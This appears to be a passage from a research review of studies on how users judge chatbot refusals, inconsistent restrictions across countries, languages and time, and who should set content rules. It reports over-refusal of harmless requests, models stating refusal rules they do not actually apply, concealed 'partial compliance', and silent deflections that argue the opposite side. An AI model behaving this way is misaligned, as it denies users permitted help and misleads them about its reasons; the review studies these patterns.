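Participants preferred full compliance even when the user's motive was malicious, and they also considered it more ethically appropriate. They rated it about half a point above partial compliance and one point above an explained refusal. A company that chose its responses by user approval would therefore answer even malicious requests in full.

The finding is weaker evidence about people's morals than it might seem. The questions looked harmless, nobody asked for instructions for a weapon, and the researchers screened the answers for harmful content. A participant might reasonably have thought that a chatbot should explain how vaccines work to anyone who asks, since it can't know who is planning a dishonest speech. Participants also had nothing at stake, because they were only playing the role of someone with a malicious motive and the harm was imaginary.

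The same features limit what the experiment shows about refusals in general. A sensible chatbot would answer most of the experiment's questions, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet. Unless the chatbot knows about the motive, refusing them is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request. An explanation might have a larger or smaller effect when the user can see why someone would want to restrict the request.

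### What Chatbot Arena votes show

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two answers to their own question and pick a winner or declare a tie. Pasch kept only conversations with a single question, because in longer ones a vote might also reflect later attempts to get around a refusal. This left 49,938 pairs of answers.

Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a language model that sorted the rest, with 88 percent accuracy on held-out examples. An ethical refusal, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, was based on legal, moral or safety concerns. A technical refusal was based on the model's limitations, such as having no access to the current gold price. If an answer gave both kinds of reason, Pasch classed it as ethical.

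Normal answers won 36 percent of their comparisons, technical refusals won 16 percent and ethical refusals won 8 percent. Ethical refusals won only 4 percent of their comparisons against normal answers. After adjusting for the models, answer length and similarity to the question, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.4 points.

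Pasch favours the explanation that people accept a technical limitation as a fact about the machine but take an ethical refusal as a judgment of themselves. This may well be right, but the votes don't test it directly, because the two kinds of refusal respond to different questions. If one model declines to give today's gold price because it lacks current data, the other may give a made-up figure, and a visitor who notices will prefer the refusal. An ethical refusal is more likely to lose to a useful answer.

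Some of the refusals that Pasch classes as ethical gave no ethical reason. In Pasch's own example, the model responds to the hacking question by apologising and saying that it can't help. The category therefore mixes refusals that moralise with refusals that explain nothing, and both Wester and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues found that people dislike unexplained refusals.

Phrasing made a modest difference. An ethical refusal's chance of winning rose by 1.6 percentage points with a one standard deviation increase in its similarity to the question, and by 9 points with a one standard deviation increase in its length. Visitors seem to prefer a refusal that engages with what they asked. But a longer refusal may contain a reason, an alternative or a lecture, and the data can't show which of these helped. For technical refusals, length had no significant effect.

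Visitors were also more forgiving when the question was plainly sensitive. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30 percent of the questions that received an ethical refusal. The refusals won 11 percent of the time and lost 43 percent of the time when the question was flagged. For the other questions, which included requests for lighthearted jokes and for help with cheating in video games, they won 7 percent of the time and lost 55 percent.

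This fits the finding that people tolerate refusals more when they can see a purpose. But the second model is probably also more likely to refuse a flagged question, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the fact that a refusal is more likely to win against another refusal than against an answer. Pasch's results for particular categories deserve even less weight, because violent and sexual requests have identical percentages of wins, losses and ties, which looks like a copying error.

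### When explanations stop helping

An explanation that makes one refusal more acceptable may not do so when refusals are repeated. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans rated a chatbot's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusals gave no reason, cited a lack of relevant information, or cited conflicting information.

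Among participants who saw two refusals, explanations raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, explanations raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't compensate for refusing too often. Participants may instead have tired of the repetition, since those who saw four refusals read each of the two reasons twice in almost identical words, while those who saw two read each reason once. Varying the wording would help separate the two effects.

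Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers less accurate than correct ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on such preferences could learn to guess in cases where it should express uncertainty.

Despite their low scores, the refusals didn't significantly change participants' overall opinion of the chatbot. This agrees with Suchman's view that people judge an organisation over many actions. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated a chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than chatbots that did. For everyone else, a few bad refusals in a 17-minute session may not have been enough to change their opinion. The result doesn't show how months of such refusals would affect them.

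### Do moral reasons backfire?

Most refusals of harmful requests already give a reason, usually a moral one, but models differ widely. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave moral reasons in 92 percent of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals.

The tone of refusals has also hardened. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4 percent. The apologies may not have softened the refusals much. Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* and found that they open with an apology but tend to make the matter seem more serious by adding moral evaluation.

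Moral criticism is a particular concern when the user is vulnerable. Li and colleagues found that about 40 percent of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm presented the request or the user's intention as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends being non-judgmental. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals interpret refusals, treats a refusal as an experience with several phases, so better wording alone would not address all of the harm.

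Moralising might backfire because people who feel that someone is threatening their freedom often become more determined to do what they wanted, a response known as psychological reactance. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested this with 158 people and a chatbot that gave advice on matters such as diet and saving water. Blunt instructions provoked more reactance than polite suggestions and left people less willing to follow the advice.

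Advice differs from a refusal because the user can ignore it. Politeness may also affect people's feelings more than their behavior. Cox and colleagues cite research in which softer wording made a refusal of a friend's request seem polite but didn't necessarily deter people from making the same request again. If accepting a rule includes dropping the request, a user can respond well to a refusal without accepting the rule.

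The case against giving moral reasons is suggestive but unproven, because Li and colleagues and Zappavigna studied what models write and did not measure how users react. A moral reason could even help. Someone who asks for a racist joke may respect a chatbot that objects to racism more than one that cites a usage policy. Pasch considered a similar possibility, but the votes went the other way.

### Pleasing refusals and candid ones

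Partial compliance, the form of refusal participants liked most, works by hiding that the model has withheld anything. Zheng and colleagues write that it creates an "illusion of compliance", and they instructed GPT-4o to make these answers appear cooperative but keep them vague. Participants noticed some of the difference. When they rated how far the chatbot had complied, they scored partial compliance 1.34 points below full compliance and direct refusals 4.18 points below it.

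Participants nevertheless rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal. The difference is too small to mean much, but an honest refusal should have scored much higher. The ratings measured how transparent the answer seemed, and a vague answer can seem open to someone who doesn't know what is missing.

Partial compliance improves the ratings by preventing users from judging the restriction, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to make restrictions more acceptable. Users who don't know that a rule applied to their request can't accept the rule or object to it. They also can't add context that might change the decision or look for the missing information elsewhere.

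How much a silent omission matters depends on the subject. A model that explains in general terms how explosives work but leaves out the quantities withholds little that an ordinary reader would want. But if it describes a country's political system and leaves out the protests without saying so, the reader gets a false picture. This is hard to distinguish from the soft censorship that Yadav and colleagues describe, and a user who discovers it may start to doubt the model's other answers.

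One compromise is to give the same general information and add a sentence about what is missing, but none of these experiments tested it. Redirection comes closest because the model openly declines and then offers something else, but participants rated it about 1.1 points less appropriate than partial compliance. The openness can't be the only cause of this gap, because the redirections also offered different and perhaps less relevant information.

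Pasch's data are more encouraging. Besides refusals, Pasch identified ethical disclaimers, in which a model states a concern but still attempts the task, for example by saying that it doesn't encourage gambling and then supplying the betting formula. After the same adjustments as before, such disclaimers lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points, about a fifth of the penalty for an ethical refusal. Users evidently mind hearing a concern much less than getting no answer. A candid partial answer would probably fall in between, since it withholds more than a disclaimer does.

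Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and found that they rarely used partial compliance. The researchers asked neutral questions they had written themselves and 440 questions that looked harmful, first without a motive and then with a harmless or malicious one. The models' responses often changed when a motive was given, but partial compliance was the rarest form of refusal when the motive was malicious. GPT-4 models used direct refusals most, and Claude used redirection most.

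Training may be part of the explanation. Developers often train a chatbot to produce answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Zheng and colleagues tested six models: five reward models and GPT-4o, which they asked to act as a judge. These models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious.

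This is a mismatch between training and what users prefer, as Zheng and colleagues say, but the reward models aren't necessarily what needs correcting. If a user states that they want to mislead people about vaccines, an open refusal is defensible and more honest than a vague answer. More worryingly, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first for the harmful-looking questions whatever the motive. Developers who train on different reward models could end up with quite different restrictions without choosing them.

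The refusals that Li and colleagues collected suggest that models can refuse openly and still help. About 90 percent of the refusals were explicit, and 39 percent went on to give substantive help with something safer. Many others only offered such help. Because the study had no participants, it can't show whether users like open refusals with help as much as answers that conceal a refusal.

### Would a legal reason work better than a moral one?

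None of these studies gave people the same refusal with different reasons for the restriction. Nahar and colleagues came closest to varying the reason alone, and they found no difference between refusals citing insufficient information and those citing conflicting information. But both reasons amount to not knowing the answer, and neither involves a rule against giving it. Pasch's ethical and technical refusals were responses to different questions, while Wester and colleagues' refusal styles differed in tone, helpfulness and the reason given.

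A better experiment would have the model refuse one request, such as the flyer criticising the king of Thailand, and vary only the explanation. The model could cite Thai law, a risk to the person distributing the flyer or its maker's policy. An Australian might ask why Thai law applies to them, whether the flyer would endanger anyone in Brisbane, or why an American company should protect a king. The results could differ in Bangkok, where the law applies and the risk is real.

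Those results can't be predicted from the current evidence. Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, through the online platform Prolific, and visitors to Chatbot Arena are a self-selected group. The requests were also mostly non-political. Nahar and colleagues excluded politics and religion, and Zheng and colleagues covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Refusals of political requests might need better reasons, because users can suspect the company of taking sides.

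On many political questions, however, a model can give a balanced answer instead of refusing. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Some answers argued for one side, while balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

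Both sides gave the balanced answers high approval, differing by less than 5 percent on average. People approved more of answers that argued for their own side, but by less than 10 percent on average. Stray and colleagues didn't include refusals in their comparison, though they mention that a refusal might be free of slant and still not win the most approval. If a balanced answer satisfies most people on both sides, a company will struggle to find a reason that makes a refusal look better than that answer.

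Stray and colleagues argue that their approach works in any political system, because it requires only approval ratings from people on each side of an issue. But the approach also requires that people on each side can say what they think. In a country that punishes criticism of its ruler, a balanced answer could itself be illegal, and people who are afraid to object might give a refusal high approval ratings in a survey.

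## When do restrictions look inconsistent or arbitrary?

When a chatbot gives a reason for refusing, users can check whether it applies that reason consistently. If it refuses to write a poem mocking one president on the grounds that it stays out of politics, a user may ask for a poem mocking another. Answers can differ between comparable targets, such as two presidents, between languages, and between models, even from the same company. They can also change over time, so that a request that worked in August fails in September.

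A restriction looks arbitrary when nothing about the cases seems to justify treating them differently. Some differences do have a reason. A flyer against a ruler who jails critics may carry more risk than one against a ruler who doesn't, and a model's answers may change between August and September because the company corrected a mistake. Telling whether a difference is arbitrary takes many comparisons, which researchers have made by sending models thousands of nearly identical requests.

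### Criticism of ten governments

The Oversight Board's flyer test was part of a larger study that it ran in March 2026 and published in July. The Board compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

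The targets in each place were a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. The Board asked ten models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, for three yes-or-no opinions, and for two pieces of writing about violence. It wrote every request in English and sent each one five times from Australia, which produced 13,524 usable answers.

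Models refused 14 percent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive places. The Board counted deflections, such as a flyer without any criticism, as refusals. After accounting for differences between models, places and targets, it estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten places (confidence interval 2.8 to 27), but even the low end is a large difference.

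The averages combine models that behave very differently. The table gives the percentage of flyers and limericks that eight of the ten models refused.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
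| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 refused more often than Llama 4 Maverick overall, but it treated the two groups almost equally. A user who minds unequal treatment would have more reason to complain about Llama, while one who just wants a flyer would have more reason to complain about GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of the requests about restrictive places, but the other Gemini model refused nothing. Google made both, so a company-wide rule against such material is unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's refusals.

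Requests for opinions showed no such gap, with models refusing 41 percent of them for both groups of places. Models also refused nearly all requests involving violence, at 94 percent for the permissive places and 92 percent for the restrictive ones. The gap appeared when the user wanted critical material to use, not whenever a restrictive country was the subject. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks.

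The Board suspects that developers' choices largely determine whether a model gives political opinions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer but was among the models most reluctant to give an opinion, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models almost never refused.

The opinions themselves did differ, with models more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest when the government was restrictive. The accompanying reasoning mentioned risk in 57 percent of the 232 such answers about restrictive governments, compared with 12 percent of the 145 about permissive ones. A few models that rarely refuse supplied most of these answers, so the result may not hold for other models.

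Taiwan, a democracy with strong protection for speech, doesn't fit the pattern. It had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan and 7.5 percent of those about the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law can't explain this, but the models may respond more to how contested a subject is, or to associations with China, than to the law of the place the user wants to criticise.

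The Board acknowledges limits to its test. It reached the models through cloud services with the optional safety filters switched off, so people who use the companies' own apps may get different answers. It used few prompts, one language and one location, and the companies change their models often. The study establishes that models treat the two groups of places differently, but not that the laws used to sort the ten places are the cause, because those laws correlate with many other conditions, such as the danger of protesting there.

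### A rule against criticising leaders

The clearest inconsistencies concern named leaders. The table shows how many of five requests for a protest flyer each model refused.

| Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
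| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In one refusal of a flyer against Erdoğan, Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that its rule against such material covered "any political figure, regardless of country", but it never applied the rule to Trump or Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise Xi on the grounds that it doesn't attack or critique specific world leaders, but it wrote all 30 flyers against the first six leaders in the table and two of the five against Xi.

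The starkest contrasts are unlikely to be due to chance. If Claude Sonnet 4 were equally likely to refuse a flyer against Xi and one against Trump, the probability of five refusals for Xi and none for Trump would be at most about 1 in 1,000. Smaller gaps are much weaker evidence of unequal treatment, because a model that treats Boric and Ishiba alike could easily refuse one flyer against Boric and two against Ishiba.

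A defender of the refusals could argue that these leaders aren't comparable because some are more dangerous to criticise, even for a protester in Brisbane, who may have family in Saudi Arabia. On this view, the models are right to be more careful with some leaders, and only their explanations are wrong.

But the refusals don't closely match the risk to protesters. Turkey is one of the five places that punish criticism, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Llama wrote four of the five flyers against the Saudi crown prince and none against the king of Cambodia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of the five against Taiwan's president, though protesters there face little legal risk.

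### Why a model's stated reason proves little

A model writes an explanation for a refusal like the rest of its answer, by producing words that fit the conversation so far. It keeps no record of which training examples made it refuse, so it can't look up the cause. If its training data contained many refusals that mention general rules, it may mention a general rule whether or not one exists. The Board treats such explanations as clues to a model's data and training, and warns that users may mistake them for factual accounts because the models sound confident.

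In about 70 percent of its refusals, GPT-4.1 gave the explanation that the Wikipedia article was too long to repeat. Dai and colleagues tested this from mid-August 2025 by shortening these articles to 19,000 characters, roughly the median length in their collection, and asking again. Some requests then succeeded, but GPT-4.1 refused others again, still citing length.

Other explanations for refusals also failed when the researchers compared cases. GPT-5 declined to repeat the article "Tech bro" because it contained recent claims that the model couldn't verify, but it repeated many other articles about recent events. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licences let anyone reproduce its text with attribution.

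A model's explanation for a refusal may still be partly true. Gemini 3 Pro refused nine of the ten flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and its reasoning nearly always mentioned lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch. Its training had probably linked those kings with those laws. But the model could have learned the link from news reports about prosecutions, and its reasoning would then read much the same as if Google had told it to obey Thai law.

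### The same question in six languages

The Board wrote only in English, so its study can't show whether a Thai speaker would have received the same answers. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) compared answers in the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in each language the model supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3 percent were refusals.

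The language with the most refusals depended on the model. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused especially often in Russian, and YandexGPT also did so in Spanish. Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese. The French model Mistral and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic.

Refusals also depended on where the political figure was born. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about people born in Russia, and DeepSeek and Qwen about people born in China. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues conclude that restrictions mainly fit the provider's domestic audience. That describes the Russian models well, but many of the others did not clearly refuse more often about figures from their own country.

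Some of these refusals may reflect a lack of knowledge, because the count includes answers in which a model said it didn't know the person. Models are usually trained on less text in some languages than in others, so refusal rates can differ between languages without any restriction. This could explain Mistral's results in Arabic, for example, where there is no obvious political motive. It is a less likely explanation when a Russian model refuses most often in Russian, presumably its strongest language.

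A model can also refuse about equally often in two languages but on different topics. Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same Wikipedia articles in English and in Chinese translation. On topics that are sensitive in China, it refused 31.4 percent of the English texts and 30.5 percent of the Chinese ones. In English, it refused texts about freedom of speech and liberalism most often, while in Chinese it most often refused those about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

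Refusals in English sometimes came as a written apology, while refusals in Chinese tended to come as an error code. A user who sees an error code could easily mistake a political restriction for a technical fault and so form no opinion about its legitimacy.

### Restrictions that nobody chose

A model can answer the same question differently in two languages even before anyone at an AI company makes a decision about content. Models learn from text, and in some languages a government has influenced much of that text by deleting criticism and publishing its own version of events. A model may therefore have learned about a subject mostly from state newspapers in one language and from a wide range of sources in another.

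PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a study in which scholars at American universities questioned chatbots in several languages. They concluded that American models are vulnerable to foreign controls when they learn from government-influenced text in other languages.

Noels and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, the standard script in mainland China, but not when they wrote in traditional characters, the standard script in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A company rule could explain this only if it treated the two scripts differently. It is more likely that the models learned from censored text in simplified characters and freer text in traditional characters.

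This mechanism doesn't easily explain the Oversight Board's results, because the Board asked its questions in English. But models can also pick up associations from English text, such as reports that Thai courts have jailed people for insulting the king. The Board suggests that such associations may explain the weaker differences in its data. It attributes the more consistent differences to later training, in which developers shape how a model responds to requests.

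It is harder to judge whether a restriction is legitimate when nobody chose it. Nobody can justify the rule, and an accusation of deliberate censorship would be false, but the user gets the same refusal as if it had been intended. A company that learns of the pattern and leaves it in place has decided to keep the restriction.

### Changes over time

Restrictions can change without an announcement, and noticing this requires asking the same question repeatedly. Dai and colleagues collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues and had models repeat them every two weeks during the summer of 2025. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent about a week later.

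OpenAI had not announced any change on abortion. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication that same week, and Dai and colleagues speculate that it may have had an influence. The percentages are also based on few articles. GPT-5's rise from zero to 20 percent came from two newly refused pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

The researchers therefore sent some requests to GPT-4.1 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times, and the other 12 times it avoided repeating the article without openly refusing. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular monitoring.

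These repeats support the conclusion that GPT-4.1 had become stricter about abortion. They also show that a single request can be misleading, since one user in four would have found no restriction on that last article, while the others might have reported a ban.

Refusals on controversial subjects seem to have kept falling since early 2025, when The Future of Free Speech had already found a decline. In another audit in August and September 2025, the organization sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to eight models (The Future of Free Speech, 2025). The models refused about 17 percent on average, compared with about 25 percent in the previous test. Individual rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 to 47 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.

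Some of this fall comes from differences in the models and prompts tested, but refusals also fell for all three companies included in both the first and the latest audit: from 64 to 27 percent for Anthropic, from 54 to 9 percent for Google and from 29 to 20 percent for OpenAI. The audit sent each prompt only once, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

Most of the change came from requests for Facebook posts. Anthropic's model listed the arguments for a controversial position every time in both years, but it refused to write all the posts in 2024 and 42 percent of them in 2025. As with the Oversight Board's flyers, every model except DeepSeek was more cautious about writing text that a user could publish than about discussing the same subject.

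A user may find it odd that a chatbot will set out the case for a position but then decline to write a post making the same case. The reason for this caution is that a post can mislead or offend people who never asked for it.

### Writing for one side only

A model can refuse few requests and still treat the sides of an issue unequally. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (February 2024) reported, based on anecdotal evidence, that chatbots were often willing to support one side of an issue but not the other. In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) tested for this problem with questions generated automatically from news headlines. They asked models to answer each question both ways and to write a social media post for each answer.

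The models never openly refused. But when Greene and Shapiro asked for posts that answered no, a GPT model and DeepSeek each wrote posts that answered yes 22 percent of the time. The reverse happened less often, 11 percent of the time for GPT and 13 percent for DeepSeek. These deflections are unusually blunt because the user receives an argument for the opposite view.

The affected topics differed by model. GPT was reluctant to produce posts against free speech principles, while DeepSeek was reluctant to produce posts claiming that China is destabilising the Middle East. Greene and Shapiro attribute such differences to the companies' design choices, since they think the training data probably don't vary much between large commercial models. This conclusion may be premature, because the same model can behave very differently in simplified and traditional Chinese. Some of the reversed posts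 may also be errors, as a model can misread a request to argue for "no" when the question contains a negative.

### Do users notice, and do they mind?

These audits all measured what models write, not whether users thought the differences were unfair. Dai and colleagues warn that unexplained changes could reduce trust, but they didn't measure trust. The audits therefore don't show how strongly inconsistency affects the perceived legitimacy of a chatbot's restrictions.

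Tyler's account of procedural justice treats neutrality as part of a fair decision, which is one reason to expect inconsistency to affect how users judge restrictions. But users can't see most inconsistencies in an ordinary conversation, and only someone who uses two languages can compare the answers in both. Differences between models are easier to see, since many people use more than one. They may also be easier to accept, just as readers expect two newspapers to have different editorial policies. Differences between two models from the same company, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, are harder to defend that way.

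Many users probably learn of inconsistencies from other people's complaints. Greene and Shapiro mention a 2023 claim that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but refused to write one praising Donald Trump. Such a pair of responses is easy to understand and share, and it suggests bias more strongly than either response would alone.

Comparing single responses about two politicians can also mislead. Suppose a model randomly refuses 30 percent of requests for a poem about any politician. Someone who asks for one poem about each of two politicians will get one poem and one refusal 42 percent of the time. People are more likely to share those results than matching ones, so even a model with no bias would regularly produce examples that seem to show it. The Board's five repetitions per leader guard against this much better than a single screenshot does, and the 100 repetitions by Dai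 and colleagues do better still.

Even clear evidence that users resent an inconsistent model would be hard to interpret, because someone who gets a flyer against Trump but not against Xi has been treated unequally and has also not received a flyer they wanted. An experiment could separate the two complaints by comparing a chatbot that refuses both flyers with one that refuses only the flyer against Xi. People should prefer the first if they care mostly about equal treatment and the second if they care mostly about getting help. The evidence that users judge refusals largely by how much help they get suggests that more people might prefer the second, at least among those with no stake in Chinese politics.

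Consistency alone wouldn't make a restriction acceptable either. Dai and colleagues counted the articles that a model repeated on some dates and refused on others. They found 173 for GPT-4.1 and 62 for GPT-5, but only seven for DeepSeek in English and three in Chinese. DeepSeek refused nearly a third of the articles on topics sensitive in China, and it refused the same ones almost every time. A user who tested it repeatedly would find a stable rule but could still reject it as political censorship.

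## Does it matter who sets the restriction?

A user who rejects a restriction may object to the rule itself or to whoever made it. A chatbot's rules can come from company staff, outside experts, members of the public, a legislature or the user's own settings. The most careful experiments on who should decide are about social media, and they compare decision-makers that a company might appoint. Surveys comparing companies with governments have begun to cover AI, but they seldom include questions about what a chatbot may write.

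### Experts, algorithms and juries

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, asked 93 American Facebook users to judge decisions about real posts. The researchers chose posts that involved hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence and had divided opinion in an earlier survey.

Each participant saw four decisions, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users. A computer had actually chosen at random whether each post stayed up and which decider was named. This random assignment makes it possible to separate Tyler's procedural account from the substantive one.

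Participants rated whether they were satisfied with how the decider handled the post, whether they trusted it, whether it could be fair, whether Facebook should keep using it and whether it should have the authority to decide. The answers add up to a score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. They also scored 1.0 point higher than contractors, but that difference was not statistically significant.

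Agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it. Participants said on a five-point scale whether the post should come down, and a decider's score rose by 1.87 points for each point of agreement with the outcome. The difference between the strongest disagreement and the strongest agreement is about 7.4 points, four times the gap between experts and algorithms.

That comparison slightly understates the effect of procedure, because it compares the gap between the two extremes of opinion with a change of decider. In the earlier survey, opinions on a typical post had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A difference in agreement of that size would shift the score by 2.8 points, about one and a half times the gap between experts and algorithms. The posts were also unusually divisive and the descriptions of the deciders were short, so participants, much like chatbot users, had strong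 views on the outcome and little information about the process.

A company that sets up an expert panel presumably hopes the panel will help people accept decisions they dislike. Participants rated experts higher by roughly the same amount whether or not they agreed with the outcome. Experts therefore did not reduce the effect of disagreement on ratings, although a study with 93 participants could easily miss a modest reduction.

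Half of the participants who considered experts the most trustworthy deciders mentioned their training and knowledge. Only 8 percent of those who considered experts the most impartial mentioned independence, even though companies advertise the independence of bodies like the Oversight Board. Juries are independent too, but 30 percent of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views.

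About half of participants named the algorithm the most impartial decider, usually because it has no beliefs or agenda, but a third named it the least trustworthy. Many doubted that a machine could understand context. A chatbot that refuses a novelist's request about explosives would confirm that doubt, even if it is impartial.

### Which deciders do people accept when they disagree?

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, told all 3,000 of their American participants to suppose that they disagreed with the decision, since people are most likely to question a decider's right to make a decision when they disagree with it. The decision was whether social media content should carry a "harmfully misleading" label, but participants saw no actual content.

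Each participant rated 20 deciders on five questions much like those Pan and colleagues used. The table shows average scores on a seven-point scale. The lay juries have three members, who need no qualifications. Neither the jurors nor the experts discuss the case.

| Decider | Average score |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
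| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Lay juries roughly matched experts when they had 30 members, all of whom had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and discussed the case. A nationally representative jury with all three features scored 4.21 and a politically balanced one 4.15, slightly below experts who discussed the case, who scored about 4.33. When participants chose between two deciders, they picked the best lay juries as often as those experts. Increasing a jury from 30 members to 3,000 brought no further gain.

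At the top of the ranking, Republicans rated the best lay juries above experts who discussed the case, and Democrats did the opposite.

Who decides seems to matter more in this experiment than in the Facebook one. The gap between subject experts and an algorithm covers 20 percent of the scale in this experiment, compared with 9 percent in the Facebook one. The reason may be that these participants had only the decider to judge. Someone reading a description of a jury pays attention to its size and qualifications, whereas someone looking at a post about vaccines mostly thinks about vaccines. A less likely reason is that the decider matters more to people who dislike the outcome, since Pan and colleagues found no sign of that.

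### Why would a company head rate no better than a coin?

Participants rated the head of the company, with Mark Zuckerberg as the example, level with a coin flip, but the ratings don't show why. An executive's knowledge of misinformation is an advantage over a coin flip, but an executive also has shareholders and political allies and so something to gain from the decision, and the two may roughly cancel out. The instruction to suppose disagreement may also have lowered the executive's rating more than the coin's, because a wrong answer from Zuckerberg looks deliberate rather than unlucky.

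Comments Pan and colleagues collected suggest two further reasons. Of their participants, 42 percent considered groups more trustworthy or impartial than individuals, and a company head is an individual. A quarter expected paid contractors to carry out the platform's agenda, which the company head sets.

Participants judged who should rule on individual pieces of content, which would be an odd job for a chief executive, so the results don't show that people think a company's rules are no better than chance. At AI companies, teams of staff write the rules and the model applies them, and neither experiment included that combination. Still, users who imagine a famous founder behind each refusal are probably imagining one of the least acceptable decision-makers.

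### Should companies or governments decide what is allowed?

People who have a low opinion of company heads don't necessarily want the government to set content rules instead. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports a 2024 survey of representative samples in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents said whether the platform or the national government should have greater responsibility for policies on what content is allowed.

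For social media, video sites, messaging apps and search engines, between 51 and 70 percent of people in each country chose the platforms. Majorities on the left, in the centre and on the right agreed, although people on the left were more open to a role for government. People who thought social media had harmed them were also slightly more open to one.

Generative AI was the exception. In the United Kingdom, 50 percent wanted the government to have greater responsibility, more than chose the AI companies. Slightly more people also chose the government than the companies in the United States and Germany. Men, younger people and those who like new technology were more willing to leave the rules to AI companies. The Reuters Institute notes that people in the UK are more sceptical of AI than those elsewhere, and that people may want more intervention when a tool is new. If novelty is the reason,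 support for government control could fade as chatbots become familiar.

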